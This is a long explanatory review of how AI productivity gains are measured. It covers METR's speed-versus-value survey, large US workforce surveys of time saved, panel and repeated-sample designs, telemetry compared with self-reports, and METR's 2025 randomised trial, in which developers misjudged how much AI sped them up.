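The proof assumes that people use a fixed number of hours as well as they can, and that twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. If the new mix of work would take P times as long without AI, then before AI the person could have done 1/P of that mix in the same hours, for 1/P of its value. They chose the old mix instead, so it was worth at least that much, and the new mix is worth at most P times as much as the old one. If AI makes the old mix L times faster, the person could now do L times as much of it, so whatever they do instead must be worth at least L times the old output.

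METR (2026), a note for a wider audience, describes an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests (proposed changes to code). Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer, still splitting the day equally, finishes four documents and eight pull requests. The old tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, a speed gain of 8/6 = 1.33x. The new tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 12/8 = 1.5x. If the day's value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 1.41x.

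The three numbers differ more when AI has a bigger effect. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the speed gain on old tasks is 1.67x, the value gain 2.24x and the speed gain on new tasks 3x. METR's respondents reported similar figures, so a gap of that size between speed and value doesn't have to mean that anybody answered badly. METR had expected a wider gap because it imagined many academics using AI to build small websites that would once have taken them 30 times as long. Someone who spends a tenth of the week that way has a speed gain of 0.9 + 3 = 3.9x even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of their work.

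METR calls a task that people do only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task". Cunningham and Whitfill write that one of them began making apps for private use once Claude could produce a working one from a single request. Cutting months of work to minutes felt like an enormous gain, but he had made almost no such apps before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him compared with the effort. For tasks like these, the gain in speed can overstate the gain in value by any factor.

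Epoch AI found a professional version of this among 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Language models estimated how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, these estimates added up to more than 24 hours a day on 8% of the contributors' working days. Without AI, the contributors could not have done that much in a day and would have produced something smaller or different. Epoch therefore treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved.

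The ordering can fail if people misjudge where AI helps. The analyst moves 40 hours to dashboards because she believes they are worth 2 units each. If they are worth only half a unit each, her output falls to 140, less than she produced without AI, even though her speed gain is still 3.25x. People also use AI for practice, which lowers their output now, in the hope of benefiting later. And speed gains can leave out some benefits entirely, such as when AI lets someone take on more valuable work that they could not have done before.

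METR applies the same reasoning to an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that Claude could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. Their calculation assumes that Claude cuts the time for a task by 80%, based on people's actual requests. METR replies that people may bring Claude mostly the parts of a job that it does quickly, and may do more of those parts than they used to. For example, a translator who gets a paragraph into French five times faster is not necessarily five times faster at translating overall. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* finds this example unconvincing, because chatbots can do translation and writing from start to finish. The brief says, however, that Cadillac tasks may explain why large personal gains have not shown up in national statistics, perhaps better than measurement error or slow adoption does.

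### How believable are the answers?

METR asked about value in three ways, partly to see whether people would contradict themselves. It gave each response points for warning signs. For example, a response got one point if the months and copies answers differed by a factor of three, and another if they differed by a factor of ten. It got at least three points if AI was a help by one measure and a hindrance by another. METR discarded 10 of the 359 responses for scoring more than five points. Only about a third of respondents had no points, and the most common problem was a breakdown of working time that added up to at least 150%. Most of METR's main results stay the same if the cut-off moves, but the median speed gain of 3x can change.

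The three value measures were moderately correlated. The fraction and months questions should have given about the same gain, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between them. The Financial Times reports that the fraction question produced the lowest estimates.

Rethink Priorities' *Adoption and uses of LLMs among U.S. tech workers* shows a similar pattern. In early 2025, the think tank asked one group of tech workers how their productivity compared with the time before they used language models, and the average answer was 1.22x. It asked another group to imagine losing the models, and they expected on average to be 0.88 times as productive, which implies a gain of only 1/0.88, or 1.14x. Some of the difference comes from averaging. If one person would keep all their productivity without the models and another would keep half, the average is 0.75, which implies a gain of 1.33x, but their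 individual gains of 1x and 2x average 1.5x. METR reports medians, which largely avoid this problem. The first group's answers may also be higher because they include other improvements since then, such as greater experience.

Consistent answers can still be wrong, because someone who wrongly believes that AI doubles their output can say so in three different ways. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers had overestimated the time AI saved them by an average of 40 percentage points, so METR looked closely at the seven people who answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. Two had put work online that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both were exaggerating. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. One did seem to be getting an impressive amount of work from agents, though METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than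 in value. The remaining two gave too little detail to judge. The review was informal and covered only a few extreme answers, and the reviewers already suspected exaggeration, so it is weak evidence about whether someone who answered 1.5x was exaggerating.

METR's own employees reported the lowest value gains of any group it examined. Their knowledge of the earlier trial may have made their estimates more realistic, or it may have made them too cautious. AI may also really help them less, because they do different work or have less freedom to switch to tasks that suit it. METR leans weakly towards thinking their estimates are more realistic, but the survey cannot show which explanation is right.

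Because multiples are abstract, METR also asked people how much of their salary they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29%. If pay exactly matched the value of someone's work, a person whose work was 1.4 times as valuable with AI would lose 1 − 1/1.4 = 29% of their pay without it, and a person whose work was twice as valuable would lose 50%. The median answer therefore fits the bottom of METR's range surprisingly well.

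It may be a coincidence. Employees generally don't lose pay when a tool disappears for a month, and most of the value of their work goes to their employer. The question was also hypothetical, and some people named more than their salary. METR did not know the actual salaries, so it had Claude estimate them from each person's employer and location. METR suggests that a future survey could actually take AI away from some participants for a month, so that careless answers would have consequences, and could ask employers the same question. It would also like to ask about other tools, because the figure would be less impressive if people would also give up 29% of their pay for email.

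### Time saved across the workforce

METR's respondents write software and do research, and AI is unusually good at helping with both. Two large American surveys from 2026 cover workers of every kind.

*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 adults, including 20,275 workers, conducted between June and August. Of the workers, 45% use AI for their job at least once a month, and 33% say it saves them at least an hour a week. The 9% who say it saves them eight hours or more account for over half of all the hours saved.

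An average hides how unevenly these savings are spread. Even if each person in the 9% saved exactly eight hours a week and everyone else who saves time saved exactly one, the average would be 58 minutes per worker. That would suggest a typical worker saves about an hour a week, but two-thirds of workers save less than an hour or nothing at all.

Much of the inequality in time saved comes from who uses AI at all. Among workers with a graduate degree, 59% save at least an hour a week, compared with 20% of high school graduates. But 74% of the graduate degree holders use AI monthly, against 30% of the high school graduates. Among monthly users alone, the shares who save at least an hour are therefore about 80% and 67%, a much smaller gap. Industries differ at least as widely, from 74% of workers in information and technology to 20% in hospitality and service.

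Lazer and colleagues also valued each hour by the worker's household income, and on that basis a tenth of workers receive 68% of the benefit. Household income is a rough measure of what an hour of someone's work is worth, since it includes a partner's earnings. Among users whose employer had given them formal training, 83% saved an hour, compared with 67% of other users, but firms may offer training mainly where AI is already useful.

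The government's figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). In March 2026, 55% of workers told the bureau that they had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks, and 70% of those had used it in the past week. The bureau asked these recent users how many more hours their work would have taken without AI. Multiplying the share who gave each answer by 0.55 × 0.70 gives the approximate share of all workers.

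| Answer | Share of those who used AI in the past week | Approximate share of all workers |
|---|---|---|
| AI saved more than four hours | 15% | 6% |
| Three to four hours | 15% | 6% |
| One to two hours | 31% | 12% |
| Less than an hour | 25% | 10% |
| No time | 10% | 4% |
| AI made the work take longer | 3% | 1% |
| Did not use AI for work that week | not asked | 62% |

CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* applies the one-third who saved one to two hours to all of the 55% of workers who use AI, though only a smaller group answered that question. This would mean that 18% of the workforce saved that much time, instead of 12%.

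The median recent user saved one to two hours, and the median worker saved nothing. The average is harder to work out because it's unclear how much more than four hours the top group saved. If that group saved six hours each and the people AI slowed down lost an hour each, the average is about two hours for recent users and 46 minutes for all workers, or 1.9% of a 40-hour week. If the top group saved ten hours each, the average for all workers rises to an hour.

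Bick, Blandin and Deming report a similar number in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. Their survey uses nearly the same question and also caps answers at four hours. It found that employed adults saved 2.2% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, with non-users counted as zero. The agreement suggests that the answers are stable across samples, but people in both surveys could be misjudging the time in the same way.

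The Northeastern figures are higher. About 6% of all workers in the Census survey saved more than four hours, but 9% of Northeastern's workers reported saving at least eight. The surveys took place a few months apart, and Northeastern's figures are for hours saved a week in general, while the Census Bureau asked about one particular week. The difference in samples may matter more, because Northeastern recruited people online rather than at random, then weighted the results by age, gender, education, ethnicity and type of area. That weighting cannot correct the results if the people recruited are more comfortable with computers than others of the same age and education.

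METR's speed gains are on a different scale. Someone who works 40 hours and would have needed four more without AI has a speed gain of 1.1x, and eight more hours would make it 1.2x. A gain of 3x would mean 80 more hours. In the Census survey, someone who saved 80 hours would tick the same box as someone who saved five. If one worker in a hundred saved 80 hours, they would raise the workforce average by about three-quarters of an hour, nearly doubling the lower estimate.

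### What people are asked to imagine

Suppose a claims clerk used to spend ten hours a week writing ten reports, and with an AI assistant she now writes fifteen in the same time. If a pollster asks whether report writing takes less time than before, she says no. If the pollster asks how much longer this week's reports would have taken without AI, she says five hours. To say how much of her value she could deliver without AI, she needs to know whether the five extra reports were useful.

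Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults from a panel that the polling firm Ipsos had recruited at random from postal addresses. Workers compared how long individual tasks took with how long they had taken in the past. They reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% of those where it did most or all. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, though not necessarily because AI slowed people down. Epoch notes that they may be doing more of the task or doing it better. In a Gallup survey described in Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), frequent users said that they spent less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work, but most noticed no change in how much they collaborated or how much mental effort they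 put in.

| Survey | What people compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, speed | The same tasks with and without AI | Median 3x |
| METR, value | Work of the same value with and without AI | Medians from 1.4x to 2x |
| Rethink Priorities | Productivity now and before using AI | Average 1.22x |
| Rethink Priorities | Productivity now and after losing AI | Average 0.88x |
| U.S. Census Bureau | Last week's work with and without AI | 61% of recent users saved an hour or more |
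| Epoch AI | Time a task takes now and before | Less time on 37% to 53% of AI-assisted tasks |

The Census question is clearer than a comparison with the past because it holds the amount of work fixed. But it uses this year's work, including anything people do only because AI made it easy, so the resulting estimates of hours saved are open to the same objection as METR's speed gains. These estimates also don't measure time off. In the Northeastern survey, 66% of workers at workplaces where almost everyone uses AI said their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25% at workplaces where only a few people use it.

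People may also leave out some of the time they lose when using AI. Newport's *AI Isn’t Breaking Work. It’s Already Broken* discusses a survey of 6,000 digital workers who said AI saved them 11 hours a week on average, although only 13% reported any improvement in their company's performance. Rebecca Hinds, who heads the institute behind the survey, thinks the workers did not count all the time they spent waiting for agents to finish or switching between several tools to get a usable answer.

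The other Financial Times writer sees a more basic problem in that employees can't easily tell what their work is worth to the whole organisation. An engineer who writes code twice as fast adds little if the colleagues who review it can't keep up. METR recommends that future surveys ask managers, or people who study productivity inside the company, about value. The newsletter suggests also asking customers, where there are any.

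## What is learned by asking people again months or years later?

Most of these surveys record what people think at one moment. An employer that renews its licence every year also wants to know whether staff find the assistant more useful than before. There are three common ways to find out.

To compare this January with last January, the insurance office could run a panel, asking the same clerks the same question both times. But the average can change just because some clerks don't answer the second time. Suppose 40 clerks rate the assistant 4 out of 5 and ten rate it 1, for an average of 3.4. If five of the unhappy clerks skip the second questionnaire, the average rises to almost 3.7, although nobody has changed their mind. The office can avoid this by counting only the clerks who answered both times, but the ones who dropped out may be the ones whose opinion fell.

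The office can instead draw a fresh sample of clerks each January. It then doesn't have to keep track of anyone, but the mix of clerks may differ between samples. If clerks who handle car claims rate the assistant at 4.5 and those who handle injury claims rate it at 3.5, the average rises from 3.7 to 3.9 when the share of car clerks in the sample goes from 20% to 40%.

The office can instead wait until this January and ask the clerks how useful the assistant is now and how useful it was a year ago. This takes only one survey, but it relies on memory. A clerk who now rates last year's usefulness as 3 may have rated it 4 at the time.

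### The same engineers, six months apart

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, twice surveyed a panel of professional software engineers who already worked with AI. They recruited the engineers mostly through professional networks, and 41% lived in New Zealand. In October 2024, 158 eligible engineers filled in the first questionnaire. In April 2025, 101 filled in the second, including 95 who had also filled in the first.

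Opinions about productivity hardly changed. In both rounds, 84% said they were more productive than before they used AI. Of the 95 people who answered both times, 77% gave the same rating, 14% gave a lower one and 9% gave a higher one. Nobody switched to saying AI made them less productive.

Surveying the same people twice measures change more precisely than surveying two separate samples. The average productivity rating fell by 0.05 on a five-point scale. Most of the 95 engineers gave the same rating both times, so the individual changes had a standard deviation of only about 0.5, which gives a margin of error of 2 × 0.5/√95, or about 0.1. With two separate samples of 95, differences between engineers would have raised the margin to about 0.18, and reducing it to 0.1 would have taken roughly three times as many people in each round.

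In the other questions, people rated how AI affected three aspects of their working experience and the time they spent on six tasks. The table shows some of the average ratings for people who answered twice. A 3 means AI makes no difference.

| Question | October 2024 | April 2025 | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing code (5 = much more) | 2.10 | 1.92 | no |
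| Time spent testing | 2.52 | 2.77 | no |
| Time spent reviewing code | 2.93 | 3.16 | no |
| Speed and quality of feedback (5 = much better) | 3.73 | 3.95 | yes |
| Mental effort | 3.74 | 3.60 | no |
| Uninterrupted concentration | 3.54 | 3.36 | no |

None of the six task ratings changed significantly by itself. Vella and Blincoe averaged the ratings for reviewing, testing and debugging, and subtracted the average for designing, writing and refactoring (tidying up existing code). This difference grew significantly, from 0.26 to 0.53, which they interpret as a shift from creating code to checking it. But the average for the three checking tasks only rose from 2.77 to 2.92. The engineers still felt they spent slightly less time on checking than they would without AI, though the reduction was smaller than before. Vella and Blincoe suspect the task labels don't cover some of the work, because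 an engineer who writes instructions for an assistant and judges its suggestions may not think of this as "reviewing" or "testing".

The study also describes a paradox in which productivity holds steady while the experience of working gets worse. The evidence that the experience gets worse is weaker. The share of engineers who said AI made at least one of the three aspects worse rose from 14% to 27%, but that is only about a dozen people, and the average declines in mental effort and concentration could be due to chance. With so few participants, the study could also have missed real changes.

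The other weakness is that 63 of the original 158 engineers dropped out. They resembled those who stayed in gender, experience, role, programming language, company size and country, but Vella and Blincoe could not check whether the dropouts had become disillusioned with AI. If 84% of the 95 who stayed were still more productive with AI in April, but only half of the 63 who left were, the share for the whole group would be about 70%.

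Over the six months, 82% of the panel also changed their combination of AI tools, and the average number of tools per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9. A steady rating might therefore mean that the tools improved but people's standards rose enough to offset the improvement.

### A new sample of developers every year

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has surveyed developers every year since 2011 and asked about AI since 2023. Most of the figures below come from its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) and retrospective *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The 2023 figure for trust comes from Prosus (2024), which owns the site.

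| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | question changed |
| Have a favourable view of using them | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Trust the accuracy of their output | 42% | 43% | 33% or 29% | question changed |

Developers seem to have used AI more and liked it less, at least until 2025. Stack Overflow suggested in 2024 that disappointing results might be why they liked it less. In *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), it reported that the most common frustration, which 45% of respondents named, was code that is almost right.

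Part of the fall may come from a change in who answered. In 2024, 60,907 people answered the question about use, and 75.6% of them, or about 46,000, used AI or planned to. Almost the same number, 45,873, answered the question about whether they viewed AI favourably, so Stack Overflow seems to have skipped that question for people with no plans to use AI. In 2026 it probably asked non-users too, since its trust question included an answer for people who don't use AI.

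Suppose that a fifth of the people Stack Overflow apparently skipped in 2024 would have been favourable. The figure for all developers that year would then have been

0.756 × 72% + 0.244 × 20% ≈ 59%

This is close to the results for 2025 and 2026, so if the 2025 survey also asked everyone the question, most of the drop could have appeared without anybody changing their mind. Unfavourable views rose from 6.4% in 2024 to 20.4% in 2025, as they might if a group of sceptics had joined the sample. According to *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 71% of daily users had a favourable view, about the same as the 2024 figure.

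The share with a very favourable view rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 31.6% in 2026. Adding non-users to the survey should have lowered this share, so enthusiasm among users may have grown. But the next answer option had changed from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable", which may have led some moderately satisfied people to choose "very favorable".

Other changes in the sample are harder to measure. Anyone can take the survey, and Stack Overflow advertises it mainly on its own site, blog and email list (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026). Responses fell from more than 65,000 in 2024 to 30,903 in 2026. In the latest survey, 64% said they visit the site less for simple questions, and one engineer in Vella and Blincoe's study described going to ChatGPT before Stack Overflow. If the keenest users of AI visit the site least, the survey will increasingly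 miss them.

Trust also varies by country, but changes in where respondents live probably aren't enough to explain the drop. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) puts trust at 56% among developers in India and 22% in Germany. Respondents in Germany would have to replace those in India in nearly 30% of the sample to lower the overall figure by ten points.

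The published figures for trust in 2025 also disagree. Stack Overflow's article gives 29%, down from 40%. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* gives 33%, down from 43%, and the 43% matches the 2024 survey. The 2026 survey puts the 2025 figure at 31% and reports a jump to 87%. But Stack Overflow had dropped the old scale, which ran from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", and offered new answers. The most popular, at 48%, was trusting AI when the output is easy to verify. Someone who distrusted AI in 2025 could choose that answer without having changed their mind. Only 23% said they trust AI for many tasks.

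Vella and Blincoe point out that surveys sampling new developers each time cannot show how any one developer's opinion changes, even if the questions are identical. If half of developers became keener on AI and the other half became less keen by the same amount, the average would stay the same.

### Rising expectations

A rating can also fall when the same people answer the same question about a better product. In 1980 the marketing researcher Richard Oliver proposed that customers' satisfaction depends on how a product performs compared with what they expected. Anol Bhattacherjee adapted this idea to information systems in 2001 as the expectation-confirmation model, which is meant to explain why people keep using a system.

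Suppose a claims clerk rates her AI assistant by how many of its drafts, out of 100, she can send without corrections. She gives it 3.5 stars if the number matches what she expected, and adds 0.05 stars for each draft above that or subtracts 0.05 for each draft below it.

| | Drafts she expected to be usable | Drafts that were usable | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50 | 60 | 4.0 |
| Second year | 85 | 75 | 3.0 |
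| Third year | 80 | 80 | 3.5 |

In the second year, a new model gives her 15 more usable drafts, but her rating falls by a star because the pleasant surprise of the first year and the vendor's advertising have raised her expectations by 35 drafts. In the third year, the assistant gives her only five more, but her rating rises because her expectations have become more realistic.

In Bhattacherjee's model, usefulness also raises satisfaction directly. If P is the assistant's performance, E is the expected performance, and a and b are the weights of the two effects, then

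change in rating = (a + b) × change in P − b × change in E

The clerk's ratings in the table assume that a is 0 and b is 0.05. If a is also 0.05, her rating in the second year changes by 0.1 × 15 − 0.05 × 35 = −0.25 stars. It still falls, but only because her expectations rose more than twice as much as the assistant's performance.

This could explain why MeasuringU's recommendation scores fell between 2025 and 2026 while AI models improved. But a worse product or a different mix of respondents would also lower the scores, and almost any rating fits this explanation if researchers can guess what people expected. To test it, they would have to ask people what they expect before a new version arrives, then ask the same people how it performed. Asking about expectations only afterwards would mean relying on memory again. Researchers could also let each person try the old and new versions side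 by side, so that both are judged by the same standard.

Changing expectations should matter less when a question specifies a comparison. Vella and Blincoe asked engineers to compare their productivity with how it was before they used AI. Stack Overflow asked how favourable developers felt, without specifying what to compare against. An engineer can be disappointed with an assistant and still get more done with it than without it.

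A specific comparison doesn't remove the problem entirely, as Vella and Blincoe acknowledge. By April, someone who found an assistant frustrating in October may have a different idea of what counts as frustrating. The longer people use AI, the harder it may be to remember how they worked without it.

### Remembering last year and predicting the next

METR's survey of technical workers relied on their memory to measure how AI's effect had changed over time. One of its questions about value covered three dates, and the median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. If these are right, the typical multiplier grew by about half in the first year and will grow by another quarter in the second.

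But respondents gave all three answers in one sitting in early 2026. Someone who believes AI has improved quickly can produce a figure for last year by lowering today's, without remembering much about last year. METR's checks for bad data also slightly favoured a rising trend, because they gave warning points to responses whose gains declined over time. But the checks removed only ten responses in total, so this can't have affected the medians much.

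METR compared the remembered 1.3x with its own experiment from around March 2025, in which developers believed AI had given them a gain of about 32%. The figures agree well, although they come from different people and the developers were estimating time instead of value. METR argues that the gains in time and value were probably similar in that experiment, because having AI did not seem to change which tasks the developers did. But those developers had overestimated their gain, so the remembered 1.3x may accurately reflect what people believed in 2025 and still be wrong about how much AI helped them.

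METR would like to survey the same participants again, which would turn its single survey into a panel. Suppose an engineer reported 2x in March 2026 and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. When March 2027 comes, she reports 2.2x, so her prediction was too high. METR could also ask her what her gain was in March 2026. If she now says 1.6x, she remembers a smaller gain than she reported at the time. Going by her memory, her gain has grown by almost 40%, compared with 10% between her two reports. If many participants made the same mistake, the 1.3x for March 2025 would probably be too low as well.

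METR also hopes that checking predictions this way would make people answer more carefully. But participants might remember their earlier answers and repeat them to seem consistent.

### Comparing memory with two years of logs

Telemetry doesn't rely on people's memory because software records behaviour as it happens. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, compared the two kinds of evidence using data from JetBrains, which makes code editors. They analysed about 152 million actions on 800 devices between October 2022 and October 2024. Half the devices belonged to people who had used JetBrains' built-in AI assistant every month from April 2024 onwards, and the other half to people who had never used it.

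They also surveyed 62 professional developers once, asking how their work had changed since they started using AI. JetBrains recruited these developers separately. The last two columns of the table show how much the monthly count on an average device changed from one month to the next.

| Dimension | Said it increased / decreased | What the logs counted | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
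| Productivity | 82.3% / 3.2% | Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Code quality | 48.4% / 9.7% | Debugging sessions | no clear trend | −0.46 |
| Editing | 43.5% / 6.5% | Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Use of code from elsewhere | 37.1% / 19.4% | Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Switching between tasks | 25.8% / 21.0% | Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

Respondents' perceptions clearly matched the logs only on productivity. Most said it had gone up, and typing increased almost eight times as fast among AI users as among non-users. Nearly everyone who noticed a change in their editing said they edited more, which fits the logs, but half of the respondents noticed no change. The match was weaker for code from elsewhere. Opinions on switching were split almost evenly, while the logs showed an increase among AI users and a decrease among non-users.

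The results for code quality are hard to compare. Sergeyuk and colleagues measured debugging because more of it may mean more faults. But AI users wrote more code over the two years without debugging more, which could mean fewer faults per line.

The agreement on productivity is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of characters people type measures how much they write, not how much useful work they finish. An assistant that writes code for people might be expected to reduce their typing, and over half of the respondents said they spent less time coding.

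Sergeyuk and colleagues attribute the mismatches to people's limited ability to judge their own past behaviour. The changes were gradual. The monthly number of window switches rose by 6.4 each month, so a developer could easily miss the increase, even though it reached about 150 more switches a month by the end of two years, or seven more per working day.

The study cannot show that any particular developer misremembered, because the survey and the logs cover different people. They also cover different periods, since the logs go back to October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, while 34 of the 62 survey respondents had used AI for a year or less. Some of the developers counted as non-users may have used ChatGPT in a browser. The AI users were also more active in general, so they might have increased their typing anyway. A stronger study would survey the owners of the logged devices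 at the start and end of the two years and compare each person's answers with their own logs.

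## Can people tell whether an assistant saved them time?

Researchers can check people's reports of saved time by timing their work. In a few experiments, people did some tasks with AI and others without it while researchers recorded how long each took. The same people, or people like them, also estimated how much time AI saves, so researchers can calculate the perception gap, the difference between the estimated and measured savings.

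### The four times behind an estimate

A claim about time saved compares two durations, and people can misjudge either of them. Let B₀ and B₁ be the times a person believes a task takes without and with AI, and let A₀ and A₁ be the actual times. Then

perception gap = (B₀ − B₁) − (A₀ − A₁) = (B₀ − A₀) + (A₁ − B₁)

Here B₀ − A₀ is how far the person overestimates the time without AI, and A₁ − B₁ is how far they underestimate the time with it.

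Suppose again that a claim report takes 60 minutes without the assistant and 50 with it. Three clerks each believe the assistant saves them 30 minutes, but for different reasons.

| | Believed time without AI | Believed time with AI | Believed saving | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk A | 80 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Clerk B | 60 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Clerk C | 70 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

Clerk B could correct her mistake by timing herself when she uses the assistant. Clerk A is right about that time but has forgotten how quickly she writes a report by hand, so she would have to write a few by hand again. Errors can also cancel. A clerk who believes a report takes 80 minutes by hand and 70 with the assistant may be wrong by 20 minutes about both, but still correctly conclude that she saves 10.

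The percentages below are changes in time unless the text says otherwise. Taking 20% less time is a speed gain of 1.25x.

### METR's trial of early 2025

METR ran the best-known experiment on this question between February and June 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, counts METR's experiment as the first independent randomised trial among the studies it covers.

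The 16 participants were experienced developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects had 1.1 million lines of code on average, and the developers had been working on them for an average of five years. METR paid $150 an hour. The trial went as follows:

1. Each developer listed real work that their project needed, such as bugs to fix, and split it where possible into tasks of up to two hours.
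2. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI.
4. They did the tasks in any order, usually recorded their screens, and noted the time they spent, including time on changes that a reviewer asked for.
5. After the last task, an exit survey asked how much AI had changed the time they needed.

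When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI available and 110 without. METR also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| | Change in time when AI was available |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning specialists | −38% |
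| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

The developers took 19% longer with AI and believed afterwards that they had taken 20% less time, a perception gap of 39 percentage points.

The raw difference was larger, at 34%, but by chance the tasks with AI were slightly harder. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the model

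log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + ε

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and ε is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of 0.174 gives 19%. Because developers made the forecasts before the coin toss, its result could not influence them.

The evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The confidence interval for the slowdown nearly reaches zero, but even if AI had added only 2% to the time, the developers' later estimate would still have been off by 22 percentage points. In a note on how it presented the trial, METR (2025) says the finding that people estimate poorly is much more robust and more likely to hold elsewhere. METR still put the slowdown in the title of its main graph, because playing down a measured result would have let its own expectations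 about AI shape what readers learned.

### What the developers judged well

The developers were quite good at predicting which tasks would take a long time. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. They also had some idea where AI would help most. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had predicted it would save at least a third of the time.

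A high correlation can coexist with a large perception gap because making the same proportional error in every guess doesn't lower the correlation. If a clerk using the assistant always guesses that a report took half as long as it did, her guesses have a correlation of 1 with the true times, but she still greatly overestimates how much time the assistant saves.

The developers' forecasts can show which of the four times they got wrong. The exit survey cannot, because it asked only for a single number, such as 2 if AI had made them twice as fast. Becker and colleagues report that tasks took two hours on average, and tasks with AI took 34% longer than those without it before the correction for difficulty. These figures imply about 135 minutes with AI and about 100 without it.

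| | Average forecast for these tasks | Approximate actual average |
|---|---|---|
| 110 tasks without AI | 106 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 136 tasks with AI available | 87 minutes | 135 minutes |

This is a rough reconstruction, and a few very long tasks can pull an average up. Still, it suggests that the developers, like Clerk B, knew fairly well how long their work took by hand but badly underestimated how long it would take with AI.

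### Why AI may have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not settle the other ten. Most of the checks compare small parts of the data, so the researchers treat the results as suggestive.

Unreliable output is one of the five factors. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. Three-quarters said they read every line of the AI's code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and writing the code by hand. In the screen recordings METR analysed, developers with AI available spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output, and another 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things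 up than they did without AI.

The size of the projects and knowledge that nobody had written down also seem to have mattered. One developer described knowing that a particular line had to stay because of old data, information the model had no access to.

Overconfidence may have contributed to the slowdown as well as to the perception gap. The developers could have stopped using AI whenever it slowed them down, so if they had noticed, they should have been no slower with AI available than without it. Some may have noticed and carried on because AI made the work easier. Reports on whether it did were mixed, but 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. They may have had good reasons to like it even if it slowed them down.

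### Objections to the trial

One objection in *On METR's AI Coding RCT* is that 16 developers is a small group. But METR randomly assigned tasks, so the comparison rests on 246 tasks, and each developer worked under both conditions. When Becker and colleagues accounted for similarities among tasks done by the same developer, most methods gave a similar confidence interval, and one gave a somewhat wider interval. The interval begins at +2%, so it wouldn't have to widen much to include zero. We would also learn little about other developers from more tasks by the same 16 people.

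Another objection is that hourly pay gave developers a reason to work slowly and let the AI run. They earned the same hourly rate without AI, so this explains the slowdown only if AI made working slowly more tempting. It may have, since the recordings show somewhat more idle time when AI was available. Becker and colleagues expected hourly pay to have little effect and worried that paying per task would lead developers to split up their work or lower their standards.

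Others blamed inexperience with the tools. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* notes that the one developer with more than 50 hours' experience of it worked 38% faster with AI, which is about 28% less time. But a second developer later told METR that they had misreported their experience on the form and had over 100 hours. AI had slowed that developer down, and the estimated saving for the two together is about zero. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial were slowed down about as much as the rest, and leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. Hundreds of hours of practice could still help. Becker and colleagues add that heavy users may get worse at working without AI, which would make the tools look better by comparison.

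The objection about familiar code is largely correct, and Becker and colleagues make it themselves. AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. One developer who had never worked with a feature of the version-control system Git thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Earlier experiments found that developers worked 21% and 56% faster with AI on set exercises, such as writing a basic web server. The slowdown therefore applies to experts working on large projects they know well, using the tools of early 2025.

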